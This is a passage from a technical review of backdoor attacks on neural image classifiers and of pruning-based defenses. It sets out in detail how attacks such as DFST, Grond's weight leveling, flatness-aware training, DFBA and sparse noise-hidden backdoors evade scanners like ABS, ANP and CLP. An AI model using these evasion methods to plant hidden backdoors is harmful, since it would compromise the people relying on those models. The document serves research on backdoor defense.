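The mask $m$ selects neurons, $t$ holds the values that replace their activations, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $y_t$ is the suspected target class. To keep $t$ realistic, the defender computes it as the average activation on pictures altered by $F$, a small network that acts as the trigger and may change the pictures only slightly. The selected neurons must also take nearly the same values on all the altered pictures, because Wang and colleagues saw that in six kinds of backdoor the most important 3% of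 neurons responded similarly to almost every triggered input.

If the replaced values send more than 80% of images to the target class, the defender flags the network. Average detection accuracy was 93% across four datasets and seven attacks. The method still limits the size of the mask, so it assumes that the backdoor uses a limited group of neurons instead of a single one. Spreading the response over most of the layer would violate that assumption too.

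Other scanners do not use a mask. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* reports that adversarial noise on all neurons together pushed the predictions of a benign CIFAR-10 network toward class 3, which was unrelated to any attack, and those of two backdoored networks toward class 0, their target class. *BAN* reports a similar effect. As noise on the neurons grows, a backdoored network increasingly assigns images from all classes to the target class, while the same kind of noise disturbs a clean network much less. Both methods use the whole network's sensitivity to noise, so no single neuron needs to stand out.

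*Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) scores individual neurons by their Shapley values. A neuron's Shapley value here is its average contribution to ASR when it joins a random group of other neurons. The defender estimates it by sampling some of the groups instead of trying them all. Measuring ASR requires a trigger, so the defender must first reconstruct one. The defender then prunes the neurons with the largest values and fine-tunes the network.

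### Later training methods that reduce concentration

*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) presents an attack that trains the network so that its loss changes little when the weights change, rather than penalizing activations. In tests with BadNets poisoning on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB across three architectures, these backdoors resisted pruning of the last layers better than ordinary ones. The paper attributes this to lower sensitivity to perturbation, which does not require more neurons to take part in the backdoor.

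Xu, Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence with Grond, an attack that changes neuron weights during training. They gave the defender the real trigger and pruned neurons in descending order of TAC. Clean accuracy fell as they pruned, and few neurons had a prominent TAC, so they concluded that Grond spreads the backdoor over more neurons.

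## Running a defense inside the attacker's training

The penalties that Liu, Lee and colleagues tested against ABS lower a general quantity, such as the largest change in any neuron, but include no check for whether a scanner could still find the backdoor. An attacker who controls training can check by searching the half-trained network for the neurons a defender would flag, then weaken those neurons and resume training. The attacker has to repeat these steps because further training can rebuild the backdoor around other neurons that stand out just as much. The Deep Feature Space Trojan attack (DFST) weakens the neurons by adding training images, and Grond overwrites their weights.

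### Controlled detoxification in DFST

*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a trigger with no fixed pattern. The trigger is a network that gives ordinary pictures a sunset look. It is part of a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to translate pictures between two collections, which the researchers trained on 250 photographs of sunsets and a tenth of the ordinary training pictures. The trigger changes each picture differently and is not especially subtle. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of one clean network from 91% to 55%. Three of the four researchers had also worked on ABS.

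Poisoning the training data with this trigger gave a high attack success rate (ASR), but the network learned a simpler feature than the full sunset style. In one example, a plain filter that tinted pictures purple also activated the backdoor, and ABS could reconstruct an equivalent filter. The tint alone predicted the attacker's label, so the network could fit the poisoned data without learning the rest of the style.

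Controlled detoxification removes such shortcuts in rounds of four steps.

1. The attacker runs the same pictures through the network with and without the trigger and looks for compromised neurons. If $b$ is a neuron's activation on clean pictures, $t$ its activation on triggered ones and $M$ the highest clean activation in the layer, the neuron counts as compromised when $t-b > \lambda M$ and $t-b > \gamma b$. For a channel, the activation is the sum over its grid.
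2. The attacker trains a small network, the feature injector, to alter clean pictures so that they strongly activate the compromised neurons. It must also leave the other neurons nearly unchanged, keep the pictures looking similar, and make the backdoored network output the target class.
3. The attacker adds the altered pictures to the training data with their correct labels and trains the backdoored network again. It now has to learn that the tint alone does not indicate the target class.
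4. The attacker starts over with the retrained network, and stops when the feature injector can no longer find a working feature or the computing budget runs out.

The test in step 1 can be illustrated with the invented values $M = 10$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 1$. A neuron that rises from 0.01 to 0.5 fails the left-hand condition because its rise of 0.49 is less than 2. A neuron that rises from 8 to 10.5 passes that condition but fails the other. A neuron that rises from 1 to 6 passes both. A neuron whose activation falls when the trigger appears never counts, even if the fall is important to the backdoor.

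Step 2 closely resembles the patch search in ABS, which tries to raise one neuron's activation without changing its neighbors'. The attacker uses the scanner's own method to find simple features, then trains the network not to rely on them. The feature injector limits how complex these features can be, and Cheng and colleagues made it slightly simpler than the trigger generator. An injector that could reproduce the sunset style itself might teach the network to ignore the real trigger. Because of this limit, a defender who searches with a more capable generator than the attacker used might still find the backdoor.

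For the VGG network on GTSRB, Cheng and colleagues counted the compromised neurons after each round. The count fell, mostly in the early layers, and the number of neurons from which they could train a working feature injector fell faster. They conclude that the remaining compromised neurons work together with others, so optimizing for one neuron no longer recovers the feature. They also say the trigger response moves into a larger set of neurons, although the set they counted shrank. Both can be true if many neurons now change by less than the thresholds, but their count can't show this because it omits those neurons.

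### What detoxification costs, and which scanners it faced

They tested nine networks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, faces and a ten-class part of ImageNet. Poisoning alone changed clean accuracy by less than a percentage point in seven of them and lowered it by about 2.5 points in the two face recognizers. The attack success rate was 85% and 92% for the face recognizers and at least 97.8% for the others.

A separate experiment on six of the networks measured the effect of detoxification itself. On CIFAR-10, one detoxified network was 0.3 points more accurate than its clean original, and the other two were 1.5 and 1.8 points less accurate. On GTSRB, one lost 1.1 points and two lost nothing. ASR stayed at 97% or higher. The accuracy differences are small for the sample, because Cheng and colleagues report testing each network on 200 pictures, which makes each picture worth half a point. Some of their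 figures, such as 97.8%, do not fit that sample size, so the actual number of test pictures is unclear. Detoxification took 1 to 2.5 hours per network, compared with 15 to 90 minutes for the initial poisoning.

Cheng and colleagues tested three scanners, Neural Cleanse, ABS and Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP), and none detected a finished DFST network. ULP learns input patterns that make clean and backdoored networks respond differently, but they could try it on only three networks. They attribute the failure of Neural Cleanse to a trigger that covers the whole picture. Only the ABS test isolates the effect of detoxification, because ABS detected five of the nine networks before it and none afterwards. They did not test pruning, and other researchers later found that several pruning and fine-tuning methods remove the backdoor.

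### Grond's trigger

Grond, the attack by Xu and colleagues, checks the network without using a trigger or any pictures. The trigger itself is a faint pattern, the same for every picture. To find it, the attacker trains a surrogate network $f_s$ on clean data and solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(f_s(x+\delta),\, t\big)\big]$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern, $t$ the target class and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ the largest change to any pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the limit $\varepsilon$ is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. The attacker changes $\delta$ in small steps that lower the loss and cuts back any value that exceeds the limit. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to build adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Because one pattern has to work on all pictures, Xu and colleagues call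 it universal PGD, or UPGD.

The attacker then adds $\delta$ to some training pictures of the target class and keeps their correct labels, so a person who inspects the training data would find no wrong labels. With birds as the target class, poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 means adding $\delta$ to 2,500 pictures, half of all the birds, and poisoning 0.5% means adding it to 250.

The pattern already contains features that push the surrogate towards predicting "bird", so a new network should need only small changes to respond to it. Random noise of the same size gave an ASR of about 1%. But a universal perturbation can also fool a network that has no backdoor. Xu and colleagues give no ASR for their clean network, so their figures don't show how much of the trigger's effect comes from the backdoor.

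### The channel Lipschitz bound

To hide the backdoor's neurons, the attacker uses the channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC) that Zheng and colleagues developed for defense. The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

It limits how far the output can move when the input moves by a given distance. Zheng and colleagues treat the path from the picture to channel $k$ of layer $l$ as one function, $F_k^{(l)}$, and bound its constant by

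$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \;\le\; \sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $W^{(i)}$ holds the weights of layer $i$, $W_k^{(l)}$ holds the weights of channel $k$ in layer $l$, and $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which a set of weights can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so it adds no factor. Suppose a neuron has two incoming weights, 3 and 4, so that $\sigma = \sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, and the earlier layers can stretch a change by a factor of at most 2. If the picture changes by a distance of 0.1, the neuron's output can change by at most $0.1 \times 2 \times 5 = 1$.

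All channels in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so they can be compared by $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$ alone. For a convolutional filter, Zheng and colleagues rearrange the weights into a matrix and compute its $\sigma$. The result approximates the exact value, so it is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

Their defense, Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), removes every channel with

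$$\sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big) > \mu^{(l)} + u\,s^{(l)}$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\sigma$ over the channels of the layer, and $u$ sets how far above the mean a channel may lie. They use $u = 3$ on CIFAR-10 and $u = 5$ on Tiny ImageNet. CLP took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor for a ResNet-18, which makes the check cheap enough for an attacker to repeat throughout training.

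If a layer has seven channels with a bound of 1 and one with a bound of 5, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.32. At $u = 2$ the threshold is 4.15, so the rule flags the channel with a bound of 5. At $u = 3$ the threshold is 5.47, so the rule flags nothing.

Raising the last bound from 5 to 500 would not help the defender, since the outlier also raises the standard deviation. If $m$ of $K$ channels share one high value and the rest share a low one, each high channel lies

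$$\sqrt{\frac{K-m}{m}}$$

standard deviations above the mean, however high the value is. For one channel in eight, this is $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$. In a layer of 512 channels, a single outlier lies 22.6 deviations above the mean, and the rule finds it easily. But if 52 channels share the same high bound, each lies only 2.97 deviations above, and the rule at $u = 3$ misses all of them. In general, the rule at $u = 3$ can never flag more than a tenth of a layer, whatever the bounds are.

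### Overwriting the outliers

Grond's other component, Adversarial Backdoor Injection (ABI), applies this rule after every training epoch with $u = 3$. Instead of removing a flagged channel, it replaces the channel's weights with the mean weights of the layer:

$$\theta_l^{(k)} := \begin{cases}\text{mean}(\theta_l) & \text{if } \sigma(\theta_l^{(k)}) > \text{mean}(\sigma(\theta_l)) + u\cdot\text{std}(\sigma(\theta_l))\\ \theta_l^{(k)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

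Xu and colleagues first tried setting the weights to zero, but training then failed to converge.

In the eight-channel example, at $u = 2$, the attacker overwrites the last channel. If ABI averages the channels weight by weight, the new bound is at most 1.5, the mean of the old bounds. It is usually lower because weights that point in different directions partly cancel. If the eight weight vectors were orthogonal, the new bound would be $\sqrt{7\cdot 1^2 + 5^2}/8 \approx 0.71$. The channel's old weights are scaled by 1/8 in the average, and in a layer of 512 channels they would be scaled by 1/512, which for the backdoor is almost the same as losing the channel.

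Repeating the check exposes weaker outliers that a stronger one had masked. Suppose 510 channels have a bound of 1, one has 5 and one has 50. The threshold at $u = 3$ is 7.6, so the rule flags only the channel at 50. Once that channel's bound has dropped to 1, the threshold is 1.5, and the rule flags the channel at 5 in the next epoch. Training on CIFAR-10 lasts 200 epochs, so the attacker can run the check 200 times.

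Training keeps rewarding a response to the trigger, while ABI keeps resetting any channel whose bound rises too far above the others. The network can keep the response and avoid resets by using many channels with moderate bounds. Xu and colleagues describe the result as a backdoor spread across the whole model. But ABI's rule would also allow a backdoor concentrated in somewhat more than a tenth of a layer, or one that runs through a few channels with small responses that later layers amplify, as long as no channel in those later layers becomes an outlier.

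The attacker's check also differs from the defender's. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each channel's output. Zheng and colleagues include this rescaling in their bound, whereas Xu and colleagues describe using the weights before rescaling. A channel with $\sigma = 1$ and a rescaling factor of 5 reacts as strongly as one with $\sigma = 5$ and a factor of 1, but only the second would stand out in ABI's check. Large rescaling factors do not seem to have exposed Grond, since most of its ASR survived CLP.

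ABI does not depend on Grond's trigger, and Xu and colleagues also added it to other attacks, several of which then resisted pruning better.

### What the TAC plots measure

Xu and colleagues compared backdoored networks by plotting the trigger-activated change (TAC) of the 512 neurons in one late layer of a ResNet-18, but gave no numerical summary. TAC is low throughout the clean network. In networks with ordinary backdoors, it is substantially higher, and a few neurons stand far above the rest. The sorted curve for Grond has no such peak. Xu and colleagues describe its prominent neurons as "rather limited" in the text, but state in a caption that there are none.

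These plots show that Grond has no outliers in that layer, but not that its backdoor is spread out. TAC measures how much a neuron changes, not how much the change affects the output. For example, if every neuron in a 512-neuron layer had a TAC of about 0.2, the plot would look the same whether all 512 contributed equally to the target class or five with large outgoing weights produced the entire effect.

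The size of the trigger also affects the comparison. A patch replaces some pixels completely, while Grond's pattern changes each pixel value by at most 8. Smaller changes in the input tend to cause smaller changes inside the network, so ABI may not be the only reason for Grond's lower values. The AdvDoor attack would be a fairer comparison than BadNets, because in these experiments it used the same pattern and target class as Grond.

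The TAC-ordered pruning test, in which Grond lost clean accuracy, is better evidence than the plots because it measures the effect on the output.

### Accuracy and attack success without a defense

The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 before any defense. The default poisoning rate is 5% for every attack except Grond and DFBA. DFBA has no poisoning rate because it edits weights directly.

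| Attack | Trigger or method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | – | 94.76% | – |
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 93.13% | 100% |
| Blend | Faint second image | 94.42% | 100% |
| WaNet | Warped picture | 93.60% | 99.37% |
| IAD | Different pattern for each picture | 92.88% | 97.10% |
| AdvDoor | Same pattern as Grond | 93.97% | 100% |
| Bpp | Coarser pixel values | 94.19% | 99.93% |
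| LC | Poisoned pictures keep correct labels | 94.31% | 100% |
| Narcissus | Optimized pattern, correct labels | 93.58% | 99.64% |
| Adaptive blend | Partial triggers in training | 92.74% | 99.67% |
| SSDT | Works only on chosen source classes | 93.70% | 90.30% |
| DFST | Sunset style | 95.23% | 100% |
| DFBA | Path of single neurons | 88.99% | 100% |
| Grond, 5% poisoned | Faint universal pattern with ABI | 93.43% | 98.04% |
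| Grond, 1% poisoned | Faint universal pattern with ABI | 94.26% | 93.51% |
| Grond, 0.5% poisoned | Faint universal pattern with ABI | 94.36% | 92.91% |

At 5% poisoning, Grond's clean accuracy is 1.3 points below the clean network's, and at 0.5% it is 0.4 points below. Differences this small are hard to interpret. DFST's accuracy is higher than the clean network's, which a backdoor would not normally cause, so the training recipe or chance must account for some of the variation. The clean network's figure comes from a separate experiment, in which Grond has 94.16% accuracy and the same 98.04% ASR. Using Grond's accuracy from that experiment, the gap at 5% is only 0.6 points.

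The loss in ASR is clearer. At the lower poisoning rates, about 7% of triggered pictures do not reach the target class, and only SSDT does worse. Correct labels seem to be part of the reason. When Xu and colleagues poisoned pictures of all classes and labelled them as birds, ASR was 100% at all three rates, but clean accuracy fell from 94.35% at 0.5% poisoning to 91.60% at 5%. They preferred correct labels because the backdoor survived defenses better with them.

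On GTSRB, Grond reached 95.83% clean accuracy and 95.36% ASR. Of the eight other attacks in that experiment, six had higher clean accuracy and seven had a higher ASR. On 200 classes from ImageNet, Grond reached 80.92% clean accuracy and 94.11% ASR, in the middle of the range. Xu and colleagues list no results for a clean network on either dataset.

### Other architectures

The surrogate that produces the trigger can have a different architecture from the network the attacker hands over. The table shows clean accuracy followed by ASR, without a defense, for four other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning.

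| Victim network | Trigger from a ResNet-18 | Trigger from the victim's architecture |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 92.69% / 95.31% | 92.57% / 90.10% |
| DenseNet121 | 92.39% / 95.62% | 92.38% / 81.07% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 87.70% / 96.23% | 86.92% / 92.61% |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | 85.07% / 91.83% | 85.54% / 96.24% |

In three of the four cases, the pattern from a ResNet-18 surrogate worked better than one from a surrogate with the target model's architecture, so the attacker gains little from matching the architectures. A ResNet101 reached 93.75% accuracy and an attack success rate of 99.22%.

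Vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, have no convolutional channels in their attention layers. Xu and colleagues therefore treat each attention head, a unit that combines information from different patches, as one neuron. They use the largest singular value of its weights as $\sigma$, and halve the weights of outlying heads instead of replacing them. They also double the pattern's limit to 16. On four transformers with between 85 and 303 million weights, the attack had an ASR of at least 98.8% on CIFAR-10 and between 89% and 98% on the ImageNet classes.

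Clean accuracy in those CIFAR-10 transformers was only 79% to 83%, compared with 93% or more for the ResNets. The paper gives no results for models of any of these architectures trained without the backdoor, so its results show that the attack works on them but not how much it lowers clean accuracy.

### Seeking stable weights instead of spread neurons

An attacker can also rehearse fine-tuning during training. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* describes a method, called sequential backdoor learning (SBL), that does this in two steps. First, the attacker trains on a mix of clean and poisoned pictures with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low even after small changes to them:

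$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta+e)$$

Then the attacker continues training on clean pictures only, as a defender would. This stage uses a learning rate ten times smaller and a penalty for moving away from $\theta_0$, the weights that the SAM training produced. One such penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), $\sum_i b_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$, where $b_i$ is larger for weights that matter more to what the network has learned. Researchers in continual learning developed such penalties to keep networks from forgetting old tasks, and here the old task includes the backdoor.

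Near a minimum, moving a single weight by a distance $d$ raises the loss on triggered pictures by about $\tfrac12 h d^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. If $h = 8$, fine-tuning that moves the weight by 1 raises this loss by 4 and probably breaks the backdoor. If $h = 0.08$, the same move raises the loss by only 0.04, and the backdoor survives.

The paper reports results for BadNets on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with and without each of the two ingredients. FT-SAM, the fine-tuning defense of Zhu and colleagues, itself uses sharpness-aware minimization.

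| Attacker's training | Clean accuracy, no defense | ASR, no defense | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after Neural Attention Distillation | ASR after FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 99.6% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary with SAM | 90.2% | 100% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Two steps with EWC, no SAM | 91.7% | 100% | 40.5% | 80.0% | 6.1% |
| Two steps with EWC and SAM | 92.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

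Only the combination survives all three defenses, and it does not reduce clean accuracy. On GTSRB, the full method reaches 98.1% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ordinary backdoor training. The attack is weaker on ten classes from ImageNet, where FT-SAM lowered the ASR of a Blend backdoor to 47%. The second step also needs a small learning rate, because at 0.01 the attacker's own clean training reduced ASR to 82% with EWC and to 7% without a penalty.

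Neither step refers to individual neurons. SAM may make the backdoor less concentrated in a few neurons as a side effect, since the paper links ordinary training to backdoor neurons with large weights, which FT-SAM shrinks. But flatness only concerns small changes to the weights. Pruning makes a much larger change by setting a neuron's output to zero, so a backdoor could sit in a flat region and still depend on one neuron. Unlike Grond's training, this method never checks whether a few neurons stand out.

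## Whether spreading is what makes a backdoor survive pruning

Xu and colleagues attribute Grond's resistance to pruning to its training, which they say spreads the backdoor over many neurons. Testing this would require comparing backdoors that differ only in how widely the network spreads them. The published experiments don't do that, but they include backdoors that survive pruning without any attempt to spread them, the same trigger with and without weight leveling, and backdoors that an attacker deliberately confined to a few neurons.

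### Backdoors that survive Fine-Pruning without trying to spread

Xu and colleagues tested the twelve attacks they compared with Grond against the pruning defenses Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP). In RNP, the defender makes the network unlearn clean data and then recover, and prunes the neurons that the recovery step silences. The table shows ASR on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

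| Attack | ASR after Fine-Pruning | Lowest ASR after ANP, CLP or RNP |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | 99.99% | 0.33% (ANP) |
| AdvDoor | 98.69% | 6.13% (CLP) |
| Narcissus | 96.54% | 49.18% (ANP) |
| Adaptive blend | 95.50% | 1.56% (RNP) |
| DFST | 93.84% | 3.53% (CLP) |
| LC | 93.57% | 0.38% (CLP) |
| BadNets | 71.71% | 1.06% (ANP) |
| Bpp | 18.89% | 1.89% (CLP) |
| WaNet | 4.60% | 0.49% (ANP) |
| IAD | 1.22% | 0.42% (RNP) |
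| SSDT | 0.80% | 0.60% (ANP) |
| DFBA | 0.03% | 0.90% (RNP) |

Seven of the twelve attacks keep an attack success rate (ASR) above 70% after Fine-Pruning, and only one of them, DFST, includes a step that works on individual neurons. IAD uses a different trigger pattern for each picture, but its ASR still falls to 1.22%, so varying the trigger between pictures does not by itself protect a backdoor.

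Xu and colleagues also used the real trigger to prune networks backdoored by ten baseline attacks, removing every neuron whose trigger-activated change (TAC) exceeded a threshold. For each attack, they found a threshold that lowered ASR while clean accuracy stayed high. At least five of the seven surviving attacks must be among those ten. Their backdoors therefore depended on neurons that a defender could remove without much harm to the normal task. Fine-Pruning missed these neurons because it ranks neurons by their activity on clean inputs.

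Spreading a backdoor across many channels can make it easier for Fine-Pruning to remove. Suppose a layer has 512 channels, the trigger must add 10 points to the target class's score, and the defender prunes the 350 least active channels. If five of the most active channels supply 4 points each, pruning removes none of them and the backdoor keeps all 20 points. If all 512 channels supply 0.04 points each, the total is still about 20, but the 162 channels left after pruning supply only 6.5 and the backdoor fails.

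Published results for Fine-Pruning also disagree. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 too, and four of their attacks appear above. Each cell gives the ASR after Fine-Pruning, then the clean accuracy lost in percentage points.

| Attack | Xu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71.71% / 0.7 | 4.04% / 0.7 |
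| Blend | 99.99% / 1.3 | 9.39% / 1.1 |
| WaNet | 4.60% / 0.6 | 1.42% / 7.4 |
| DFST | 93.84% / 0.4 | 100% / 16.1 |

For BadNets and Blend, the two teams gave up nearly equal accuracy, so accuracy loss does not explain their different results here, though it seemed to explain why Veldanda and Garg's results differed from those of Veldanda and colleagues. The two teams did build their backdoors differently. Yang and colleagues first trained a clean network and then inserted the backdoor into it, which may push the trigger response into neurons that the finished network leaves idle. They also poisoned 10% of the data instead of 5%, and their defender had only 100 clean pictures. Whatever the cause, the same attack with the same trigger can pass or fail this test depending on how the attacker trained the network.

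Overlap between the backdoor and the normal task can also explain survival, as *Temporal Poisoning* argues for its spiking networks. The two largest drops in ASR from pruning in that paper were 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 14 and 27 points, so they may be due to chance. The experiment also tested only the pruning stage of Fine-Pruning, without the fine-tuning that normally follows.

### The same trigger with and without weight leveling

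Adding ABI, Grond's step of overwriting channels with outlying weights, to another attack changes the training but not the trigger, so it is close to a controlled test. Xu and colleagues added ABI to their common attacks and then pruned with ANP. ASR after pruning rose for all of them, most clearly for BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and adaptive blend, and only slightly for WaNet, IAD and Bpp. They plot these results but don't list the values. Without a defense, ABI left clean accuracy and ASR largely unchanged.

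They suspect that WaNet, IAD and Bpp change the image so little that the network needs a few prominent features to react at all. Grond's trigger is just as faint, but it contains features that already push a network toward the target class. If they are right, the trigger limits how evenly a network can spread its response, because an even response works only if many moderate reactions are enough to activate the backdoor.

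The next table compares Grond's trigger with and without ABI. Xu and colleagues left ABI out of Grond for the InceptionNeXt comparison on CIFAR-10. The other rows use AdvDoor as the version without ABI, with the same trigger and target class as Grond. InceptionNeXt is a recent convolutional architecture with large filters, and FT-SAM is a fine-tuning defense by Zhu and colleagues.

| Network and data | ASR after CLP, no ABI | ASR after CLP, with ABI | ASR after FT-SAM, no ABI | ASR after FT-SAM, with ABI |
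|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 6.13% | 87.89% | 1.23% | 80.07% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 66.39% | 93.19% | 32.26% | 71.84% |
| InceptionNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 96.57% | 96.87% | 2.37% | 92.02% |
| InceptionNeXt, 200 ImageNet classes | 100% | 93.83% | 98.90% | 95.05% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that ABI is the key component against defenses that work on the weights, and their ResNet-18 results support this. On InceptionNeXt, the trigger survived pruning equally well without ABI, and on ImageNet it also survived FT-SAM without it, so for that network ABI made a difference only against fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The GTSRB and ImageNet comparisons are looser because Grond poisoned 1.74% and 0.25% of the images, respectively, while the default for other attacks was 5%.

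CLP is also a poor test of whether ABI spreads a backdoor, because ABI applies CLP's rule during training. A network trained with ABI should pass CLP's check almost automatically, wherever its backdoor is located. The ANP experiment is more informative because ANP does not use that rule.

Xu and colleagues also tried changing only the training data instead of using ABI. They poisoned 5% of the data as usual and added images containing the trigger to the other classes at a rate of 5% times a factor $\lambda$, hoping to weaken the backdoor's effect on the weights.

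| $\lambda$ | ASR, no defense | ASR after CLP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43% | 1.43% |
| 0.1 | 6.09% | 1.97% |
| 0.01 | 26.83% | 3.87% |
| 0.001 | 68.81% | 4.89% |
| 0.0005 | 90.78% | 5.84% |

No setting gave a backdoor that both worked and survived pruning. At the smallest $\lambda$, the extra poison is about one picture if the rate refers to the whole training set, so that row is nearly the plain trigger without ABI. On ResNet-18, then, leveling the weights produced a backdoor that worked and survived pruning, while this kind of data poisoning did not.

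How well a backdoor survives also depends on its trigger. When Xu and colleagues replaced the universal pattern with a separate adversarial pattern for each picture and kept the other training settings, ASR was 69.33% without a defense, 46.63% after CLP and 24.56% after FT-SAM. They also pasted a shrunken photograph of a car onto training pictures from every class and labelled those pictures as airplanes. That backdoor kept an ASR of 100% after CLP, but FT-SAM cut it to 7.39%.

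Changing only the labels and the poisoning rate had similarly large effects. When Grond's usual trigger was used with pictures of all classes relabelled as the target, ASR after FT-SAM was 0% at 5% poisoning, 46.97% at 1% and 99.04% at 0.5%. After CLP, it was 100%, 40.83% and 97.03% at the same rates. Networks trained with the same leveling rule should not differ this much if leveling is the main cause of survival. These figures have no error bars, though, and some of the differences may come from variation between training runs.

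### One neuron per layer

An attacker can also go to the opposite extreme and put the whole backdoor into one neuron per layer. Cao, Jia and colleagues, in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, do this with DFBA, which edits the weights of a finished network and needs neither data nor training. In the first layer, the attacker picks one neuron as a switch and sets its weights to zero everywhere except at the trigger's position. The attacker then chooses the trigger to excite this neuron as strongly as possible. Each trigger pixel $\delta_n$ takes its maximum value if the weight $w_n$ is positive and its minimum otherwise. Finally, the attacker sets the bias so that a triggered input gives a small positive output $\lambda$. For any other input, the output is

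$$\max\Big(0,\ \lambda - \sum_n |w_n|\,|x_n-\delta_n|\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the pixels under the trigger. Each pixel that differs from the trigger lowers the output, so the neuron stays silent unless the picture nearly matches the trigger.

In their illustration, a filter has nine weights and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Six weights are positive and add up to 2.4, and the other three add up to −1.3. The best trigger sets the pixels under the positive weights to 1 and the rest to 0, for a weighted sum of 2.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the attacker would set the bias to −2.3. A uniform grey patch with pixel values of 0.5 gives $0.55 - 2.3 = -1.75$, which ReLU turns into zero. The absolute weights add up to 3.7, so a patch that differs from the trigger by the same amount in every pixel activates the switch only if that amount is below about 0.027.

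One neuron in each later layer amplifies the signal. With a factor of 10, three such layers turn a signal of 0.1 into 100. The output layer then adds this signal to the target class's score and subtracts it from the other classes' scores.

Cao and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, an accuracy loss below 3% and resistance to six defenses, including Fine-Pruning. They also prove, under what they call mild assumptions, that several detectors cannot find the backdoor and that fine-tuning cannot remove it. When Xu and colleagues tested the attack, Fine-Pruning reduced its ASR from 100% to 0.03%, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 10.10%. Before any defense, the backdoored network's accuracy on clean inputs was 5.8 percentage points lower than that of their clean network.

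The Fine-Pruning result is expected, because the switch is silent on clean inputs, and so is the rest of the path if the attacker's edits isolate it from other signals. Fine-Pruning removes silent channels early, and losing one link breaks the path. Cao and colleagues may have pruned fewer channels or a different layer. The fine-tuning result is harder to reconcile with their proof. A silent neuron receives no gradient, but many training setups also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which might disturb a path with such a narrow margin.

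DFBA's backdoor neurons are both few and silent on clean inputs, so its collapse under pruning doesn't show that concentration was the cause. The pruning-aware attack of Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also concentrated the backdoor, but in neurons that clean inputs activate, and it survived pruning. These two attacks suggest that activity on clean inputs matters more in Fine-Pruning than the number of backdoor neurons. Some attackers also build on dormant neurons in language-model agents. According to *Lazare, veni foras*, such neurons are candidates for Fine-Pruning because they have little effect on benign predictions, but that alone doesn't establish whether a given pruning rule removes the payload.

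### Sparse changes hidden in noise

Added noise may make a backdoor hard to find even when it is confined to a few neurons. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) presents Sparse Backdoor, an attack on the fully connected layers at the end of a trained network. In each of these layers, the attacker selects a small subset of neurons, adds a component along a secret direction to their incoming weights, and then adds random Gaussian noise to the same weights to hide the change. A small optimized trigger produces a signal along the secret direction, and each layer passes it on toward the target class.

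The argument that nobody can detect this rests on Sparse PCA, a problem in statistics. Given $t$ samples $y_j$ with $d$ entries each, one has to decide between

$$y_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d) \quad\text{and}\quad y_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d + \theta\, v v^{\top})$$

where $v$ is an unknown direction of length 1 with only $k$ nonzero entries. On the left the samples are pure noise. On the right they vary slightly more along $v$, by an amount $\theta$. Here the samples correspond to the weight vectors of the modified neurons. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell the two cases apart when $k = \lfloor d^\alpha \rfloor$ with $\alpha \le 1/2$, and $\theta$ grows more slowly than $k\sqrt{\log d / t}$. For a layer with 512 inputs, the secret direction can then involve at most 22 of them. Researchers have not proved this assumption, but they have linked it to the planted clique conjecture,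 which concerns finding a hidden group of fully connected nodes in a random graph.

Choudhary and colleagues need a second assumption because a trained network has no natural random distribution to compare against. They compare the backdoored networks with copies of the original that have the same kind of noise but no secret direction. They assume that the original classifies by a wide enough margin that the noise changes none of its predictions, so every noisy copy counts as clean. A detector that never rejects clean networks must then separate these copies from the backdoored networks, which is at least as hard as Sparse PCA. The guarantee holds even if the defender can read every weight, but it is asymptotic, so it does not bound a detector's success on a layer of a particular size.

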